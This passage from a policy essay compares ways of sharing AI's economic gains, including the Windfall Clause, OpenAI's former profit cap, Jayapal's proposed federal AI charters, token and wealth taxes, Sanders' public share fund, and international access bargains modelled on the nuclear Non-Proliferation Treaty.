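They also worried that companies might use accounting to reduce what they owed. If the company with $2 trillion in profit split into two that each earned $1 trillion, together they would owe $17.6 billion instead of $170.8 billion. Treating related companies as one would prevent this, but the company could also pay inflated fees to a partner that had not signed, or spend its income on the next model before it counted as profit.

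Who should spend the money is just as open a question. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted distributors to be effective, accountable and legitimate in the public's eyes, and developers to feel comfortable signing. These aims can conflict, because a developer might feel most comfortable with a fund that spent its money on free access to the developer's own products, whether or not people needed them.

O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that taxing the profits and letting elected governments spend them might be better overall. But a willing company can adopt the clause without waiting for a political majority to pass a tax. The fund could also spend money in any country, while governments spend most of what they collect at home. The clause would be most useful if it led to a tax or filled the gap until one passed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested reducing the donation if the combined burden of the clause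 and a tax became too heavy.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI adopted a private version of this idea in 2019, when its non-profit parent set up a company that could take investment. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Any returns above that cap would go to the non-profit.

The cap lasted until 28 October 2025. The non-profit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is a public benefit corporation, which must consider the interests of all its stakeholders as well as its profits. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation still controls the company but now holds ordinary shares, and all shareholders gain in proportion when the company's value rises. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the foundation's shares at about $130 billion and said it would receive more if the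 company reaches a valuation milestone. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* valued the whole company at $500 billion, so the foundation's share was about 26%.

A simplified example shows what the foundation gained and gave up. Suppose the limits on all the investors' returns had added up to $1 trillion. If the company eventually paid out $1 trillion, the foundation would have received nothing under the cap, but would receive $260 billion as a 26% shareholder. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the foundation would have received $4 trillion under the cap, but would receive $1.3 trillion as a shareholder. The two arrangements would give it the same amount at a total payout of about $1.35 trillion. The real terms were more complicated, but the foundation exchanged a claim on extreme gains, which were the reason for the cap, for a share of moderate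 ones.

OpenAI made the exchange because it needed money. Half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring and on lifting the cap, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. A company that had signed a Windfall Clause would face the same pressure. Investors would press hardest to remove the clause once large profits looked likely, which is when the promise would start to have value.

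State officials limited OpenAI's restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that OpenAI first proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general reviewed the plan for more than a year and did not object to the revised version, which kept the non-profit in control. Attorneys general can act for the public in this way because they supervise charities, so a promise held by a charity is better protected than one a company makes to nobody in particular. Their intervention preserved the non-profit's control but not the profit cap.

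The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend $25 billion on health and AI safety, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). That is far more than most benefit-sharing schemes have ever had. However, the foundation's directors choose the recipients, and how much they can give away now depends on the value of the company they are supposed to control.

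### A charter with conditions

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, would make sharing the gains from AI a condition of doing business. Her National AI Charter Act, released as a framework on 1 October 2026, would require every AI company in the United States to hold a federal charter, as national banks do. A company that broke the terms could lose its charter and have to close. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), from her office, presents the risks of AI as connected results of market structure, surveillance and the profit motive, so Congress should deal with them together.

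The safety terms resemble those of other licensing proposals, with federal testing before the release of high-risk systems and a shutdown that inspectors could order. The terms on power and money go much further. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes several:

- Each company's board would include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a specialist in technical safety.
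- Companies would have to recognise unions and bargain with them, and could not force employees to train AI systems meant to replace them.
- A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and could not run a search engine or social network or own a bank, a retailer or a drug company.
- Companies would have to get permission for, and pay for, the copyrighted works they use.
- A Monopoly Data Tax on certain uses of personal data, together with civil penalties, would pay for cash payments to Americans called AI Bonds.

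The board seats are a way to share governance, and the AI Bonds a way to share profits. A single union director could raise objections early and see papers that outsiders don't, but the other directors could outvote her. German law gives workers' representatives up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, which makes them much harder to ignore.

Jayapal argued in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026) that the tax would return wealth companies had made by tracking people's movements, searches and shopping. So the payments depend on how companies have used data, not on how much they earn from AI. Her charter would also ban much of this tracking. Unless the tax also covered past profits, a successful ban would reduce its revenue each year, and the payments would shrink even if the gains from AI grew. The published accounts of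 the framework give neither a tax rate nor the size of an AI Bond.

The framework does not define "AI company", though everything else in it depends on that term. The term might cover only developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or it might also cover the small firm that makes the scan reader, a hospital that adapts a model to its own records, or a carmaker with self-driving software. A broad definition could seriously damage benefit-sharing. A drug company that built its own vaccine assistant might have to sell either the assistant or its vaccine business, and patients gain from the assistant only when somebody turns its suggestions into vaccines.

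The framework would also split AI infrastructure from AI systems. When asked at an event on 1 December whether Amazon Web Services would have to give up either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, Jayapal said it would, even though Amazon has its headquarters in her district (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). She compared the idea to the separation of commercial and investment banking after the crash of 1929. But the framework has the same gap here, because it does not explain how the split would work for other corporate structures.

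A new federal authority would charter companies worth less than $1 billion, and larger ones would need the approval of Congress. Every charter would come up for renewal after ten years. There is a precedent in the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1816 for twenty years. When its supporters sought an early renewal, President Andrew Jackson vetoed it in 1832 and made the bank an issue in his re-election campaign. A vote on each large AI company would give elected lawmakers real power over the industry, but it would also give every company a reason to spend heavily on elections and let a majority punish a developer for its politics. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department makes that kind of punishment easy to imagine.

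Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework, noting that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms. Removing a charter would "essentially be a corporate death penalty", according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. That penalty might be hard to use against a company whose models run in thousands of hospitals and offices, because closing it would hurt its customers too. At the end of 2026 the framework was still not a bill.

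### Taxes and public funds

A tax on AI use would raise money even while developers were unprofitable, and its revenue would grow with use. Representative Greg Casar proposed taxing tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model processes. Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'* quotes his reasoning that employers may lay off workers before AI companies make a profit, so a tax on profits could come too late. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would spend the revenue on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

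A token tax would apply equally to good and trivial uses. A clinic that put a million tokens of patient notes through a model would pay as much as a company that generated a million tokens of advertisements. Lawmakers could exempt hospitals, but they would then face the difficulty of deciding which uses are beneficial. The tax would also be hard to collect from a company that ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

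Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a stake in the companies instead. His bill, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, equal to half of a company's equity. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. A public fund would hold the shares, which Sanders estimates would be worth $7 trillion. Each year the fund would pay out 5% of its value, or $350 billion. That is a little over $1,000 for each American if the Treasury spent it all on direct payments.

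Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They could use the fund's votes to block decisions that harmed the public, so the plan would share governance as well as money. Sanders justified it by saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" (Common Dreams, *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*).

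The summary compares the fund to Alaska's, which holds about $89 billion and paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. Alaska built its fund from oil revenue over decades and spread the money across many investments, whereas Sanders' fund would start with only AI shares. If AI companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell about 5% of its shares each year to make its payments, and the public's half of each company would fall to about 30% after ten years. If the share price fell, the Treasury would owe nothing but the payments would shrink, although the summary claims that companies, not the government, would bear any loss in value.

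Public ownership would also give the public a financial reason to oppose caution. The commissioners would have to promote both public safety and financial solvency, and the bill's summary does not rank the two goals. If a pause after an accident like the attack on Hugging Face lowered AI share prices by 20%, each American's payment would drop by about $200. Some voters would accept that, but a government that regulates an industry and relies partly on its dividends has a conflict of interest. The bill would place the fund under a separate commission to limit this conflict.

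Critics objected to how many companies would have to pay. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) listed Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell among them, although their businesses began before those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The bill would give companies 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest, so that the public would own half of the AI part only. That is very little time to divide a company like Tesla, whose cars contain its software. The R Street Institute rejected every version of the idea, including milder ones. Its *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* cites an Associated Press report that both Trump and Altman had shown interest in giving the public a stake. According to the bill's summary, OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed some kind of national fund, though a fund that buys shares is very different from one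 that takes half a company.

A wealth tax would collect from the owners of AI companies rather than from the companies. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, supports a one-time 5% tax on California's billionaires. In The Nation's *AI for the People*, he added federal proposals meant to raise $4.7 trillion from billionaires and $2 trillion from corporations. Legislators would not have to define an AI company, because a wealth tax applies to fortunes from any source. But shares are hard to value, owners can move, and later legislators might not spend the money on people harmed by AI.

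Some public money goes to the industry. Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) argues that federal policy should not subsidise projects that leave communities and taxpayers with the costs. It includes his *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act*, which addresses the tax treatment of data centres. Ending a tax break is easier than taxing a windfall, and disclosure would at least show how much the public had already paid.

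### Duties to give access

Governments can also provide access to AI or require developers to provide it. The June 2026 draft from which the FRONTIER Act came would have written the National AI Research Resource into law, according to FedScoop. The programme, which began under Biden, provides data, training and other resources to people developing AI, which helps a university that wants to build its own scan reader. Governments can help people who only need to use an AI system through licence conditions, such as free use of the vaccine assistant for laboratories working on diseases of poor countries.

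US telephone regulation is a precedent for imposing duties on private owners. The government took over the lines in 1918 and returned them a year later. According to Fortune (2026), they became a private monopoly again, which officials regulated for fifty years before its break-up in 1984. Regulators could require the company to connect people at published prices, and could check whether a household had a working line. Access to AI is harder to check, because a developer could give poor clinics a slower or weaker model than its paying customers get and still claim to have met its duty.

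These instruments pay out under different conditions:

| Instrument | Pays out while developers lose money | Pays out more if one developer makes enormous profits | Reaches people abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | No | Yes, at rates up to 50% | Yes, if the fund chooses |
| Token tax | Yes | Only if people also use more AI | Only if the government spends the money there |
| Public share fund | Yes, while share prices hold up | Yes | Not as Sanders proposed it |
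| Wealth tax | Yes, if the owners are still rich | Yes | Only if the government spends the money there |
| Access duty | Yes | No | Yes, if the duty covers foreign users |

Since access is no use to a clinic without a scanner, a government would need at least two of these instruments to reach everyone.

### Owning early or redistributing later

All the tax proposals let a few people become rich and then try to take back some of their wealth. The political scientist Jacob Hacker popularised the word "predistribution" for the alternative of arranging markets so that incomes are more equal before taxes. Saffron Huang and Sam Manning applied the idea to AI in a 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*. For AI, predistribution could mean giving people shares, skills or control over computing power before the largest gains arrive.

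One argument for acquiring shares early is that they are cheaper then. Zuckerberg's options let him buy 120 million shares for $7.2 million, or six cents each, and the shares were worth $5.3 billion when he bought them. A public fund with the same options would have made the same gain without taxing anyone. Another argument is that people who have already become very rich can pay lobbyists and fund campaigns against a tax, and a company can renegotiate its promises, as OpenAI did. People who already own shares do not depend on a new vote or a company's goodwill every year. Shares in AI would also pay most when AI was doing well, which is when their owners would be most likely to have lost jobs to it.

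But nobody knew in 2005 that Facebook would succeed, and a fund that had bought into every promising start-up would have lost most of its bets. A large fund can absorb such losses, but a family with little savings cannot, and it may need cash now more than shares later. People who need cash also tend to sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold theirs cheaply to a few buyers who became extremely rich. A fund that holds the shares and pays out only the income, as Alaska's does, prevents this, though it also denies people the choice to sell.

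By 2026 investors valued the leading developers at hundreds of billions of dollars, so the cheapest time to buy shares in them had passed. The case for early ownership still applies to newer companies and to public investments. A government that pays for a computing cluster, or lends money to build one, could ask for shares in return.

### Between countries

None of the American schemes would share the gains with other countries. AI Bonds and Sanders' dividends would go to Americans, although people around the world wrote the texts and took the photographs that developers used for training. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) warns that countries without frontier developers may use AI widely and still control none of the finance, computing power or technology behind it. Those who control these can set the terms of access and keep much of the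 value. A country that depends on a foreign company's AI to read medical scans can lose access if the company raises its price or the company's government imposes sanctions.

Lewis Ho and colleagues set out four institutional models in their 2023 paper *International Institutions for Advanced AI*:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, which would build scientific agreement on opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate;
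- an Advanced AI Governance Organisation, which would set international safety standards, help governments adopt them and perhaps check that they comply;
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or buy AI and distribute it to countries that lack it;
- an AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers the computing power and model access they need for safety research.

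The collaborative is the only one of the four whose main job is to share benefits. Its closest precedents are in health, such as Gavi, an alliance of governments, companies and charities that pools demand from poor countries and buys vaccines in bulk, which lowers the price. A similar scheme would suit the scan reader well, since an international buyer could negotiate one price for thousands of clinics. It would help less with a general-purpose model that people can already reach over the internet, because the obstacles there are more often electricity, connections and languages. Ho and colleagues recognised such obstacles, and also the danger of spreading technology that people could misuse.

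COVAX, which Gavi helped to run, aimed to deliver two billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022, partly because rich countries had bought most of the early supply. A collaborative that had to compete with the largest technology companies to buy scarce computing power would probably face similar delays.

### Access in return for safeguards

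Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members agreed to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The states that already had the weapons promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

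For AI, a similar bargain could offer countries access to advanced models and computing power if they accepted monitoring of large data centres and adopted agreed safety standards. Countries with no frontier developer would then have a reason to join a safety regime whose rules they had little part in writing, because their companies and hospitals would benefit immediately and they would lose access if they left.

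The nuclear record is mixed. Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty was only part of the reason, since alliances and fear also mattered a lot. India stayed outside the treaty and tested a device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq joined the treaty and accepted inspections, but ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 war. The International Atomic Energy Agency had been checking the sites that Iraq declared. It later gained wider powers to visit undeclared sites in countries that agreed, and AI inspectors would need similar powers over undeclared data centres.

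Nuclear material is also easier to control than a model. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a supplier keeps some leverage because reactors need new fuel. A developer has even more leverage while its model stays on its own servers, but loses that leverage once it hands over the weights.

The terms could also be unfair. Many governments complain that the nuclear states have not kept their promise on disarmament. In an AI treaty, the United States and China would probably keep the strongest models while others accepted limits. The poorest countries would have little to bargain with, since they were not going to train a frontier model anyway. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies supply essential chips or the machines that make them, could ask for much more. A bargain based on threat and leverage would therefore tend to give poor countries a smaller share of the gains than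 richer ones, despite their greater need.

### What to share, and how much danger comes with it

The Centre for the Governance of AI, where the Windfall Clause also originated, compared the options in a 2025 paper, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. Countries could share resources such as computing power and data, widen access to AI systems, or transfer part of the money that AI earns. The paper found that advocates of sharing have different goals, including economic development, technological independence and geopolitical influence.

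The best option depends on which of these aims matters most. A cash transfer can pay for a scanner, a nurse and a course of treatment, so it helps a patient most in a country that has none of these. But it leaves the country dependent on foreign AI. Shared computing power lets a country build models in its own languages, if it has the engineers. Open weights give the most independence, since nobody can withdraw them.

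Releasing a model's weights openly is the most dangerous way to share, because thieves and hostile governments can download them too. Sharing money carries almost none of that risk. Giving access through a developer's servers falls in between, but the developer must then decide whom to trust in countries it may know little about. But the safer options leave control with the companies and countries that already have it.

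Suppose the developer of the vaccine assistant gave copies to 50 laboratories around the world, and each had a 1% chance a year of letting the weights leak. The chance of at least one leak within a year would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

With five laboratories the chance would be about 5%. Fifty laboratories could do much of the same research by sending their questions to the developer's servers, and none would have a copy to lose, although a dishonest user could still misuse the answers. Sharing the vaccines but not the assistant would be safest, as with the drug-discovery tool that Seger and colleagues described, but people in poor countries would then depend on someone else to decide which diseases to work on.

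When a developer gives defenders early access to a hacking model, as OpenAI did with Astra, the first group should include defenders from poorer countries, whose hospitals and banks also run software. If the early users were all American companies, attackers with a similar model could attack targets in other countries that had received no warning. In this case, sharing more widely would make the world safer, as long as the additional users really were defenders.

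### What the United Nations has set up

The UN has mostly built institutions for discussion. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments agreed to work toward a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and the General Assembly set the terms for both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and publishes an annual summary of the evidence, which must be relevant to policy but cannot recommend policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together once a year. Its first meeting is scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Both the panel and the dialogue cover only non-military uses of AI.

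The panel closely matches the commission that Ho and colleagues proposed, but the dialogue is much weaker than their governance organisation because it cannot set binding standards or inspect anyone. The United States voted against the panel's members when the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. A scientific panel requires almost nothing from the leading AI country, so the vote suggests that American support for a body that shared technology or money would be hard to win.

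The UN's nearest equivalent to a Frontier AI Collaborative was a proposed fund to help developing countries acquire computing power, data and skills. Secretary-General António Guterres was still appealing for contributions toward its $3 billion target that February. If governments met the target, the fund would provide less than 50 cents for each of the more than six billion people in developing countries. Under a Windfall Clause, a single company that earned $2 trillion a year would owe more than fifty times the fund's target every year.
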